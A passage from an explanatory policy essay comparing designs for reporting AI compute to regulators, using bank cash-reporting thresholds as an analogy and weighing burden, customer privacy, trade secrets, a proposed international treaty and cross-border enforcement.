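Bank reporting shows how burdensome reporting rules can become. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of such reports.

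The threshold has been $10,000 since the 1970s, so inflation has steadily lowered it in real terms. In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of Congress wanted to raise it. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise it to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. Faster chips affect a fixed capacity threshold the way inflation affects a fixed dollar threshold. Regular reviews would help, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires one every year.

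The burden differs greatly between the five designs. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 draft to cover at most 15 companies. Applying the same threshold to each owner's total hardware would cover more companies, but still far fewer than the number of bank customers. The objection is much stronger against a 16-chip threshold, which cost only about $500,000 to reach in 2025, and against a register of every chip.

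Privacy matters most when operators report on their customers. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers, but the regulator would still need a way to identify a customer whose total was too high. The identifiers would therefore protect customers from casual snooping more than from the government.

This objection applies more broadly to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would track chips, training runs and researchers. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, international controls and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that uncontrolled development is a greater threat to freedom, because a handful of people could come to control a superintelligent system. This argument supports a treaty only if such a system is considered likely, and it does little to justify the same powers for an ordinary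 reporting rule.

Companies would also worry about trade secrets, since a competitor could use a list of sites, chips and hours to work out how large the next model will be. A regulator could keep the list confidential and not ask for code or data, which aren't needed to check compute. The draft treaty, however, requires both for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would work under supervision, with a log of what they read, and couldn't remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

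Every design is weaker across borders. A government can require a domestic parent company to include its foreign subsidiaries' hardware or spending, but it has less power over a foreign parent. A company trigger can also cover foreign developers that sell in the country, as the EU's rules for models do. Matched declarations require foreign operators to file reports, which their own governments might forbid.

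A chip register could track exported chips if chipmakers cooperated, but someone abroad would still have to report resales. The draft treaty would restrict how many AI chips and how much chip-making equipment non-member countries could buy. This would give them a reason to join, but it would work only if the countries that control the supply agreed to it first.
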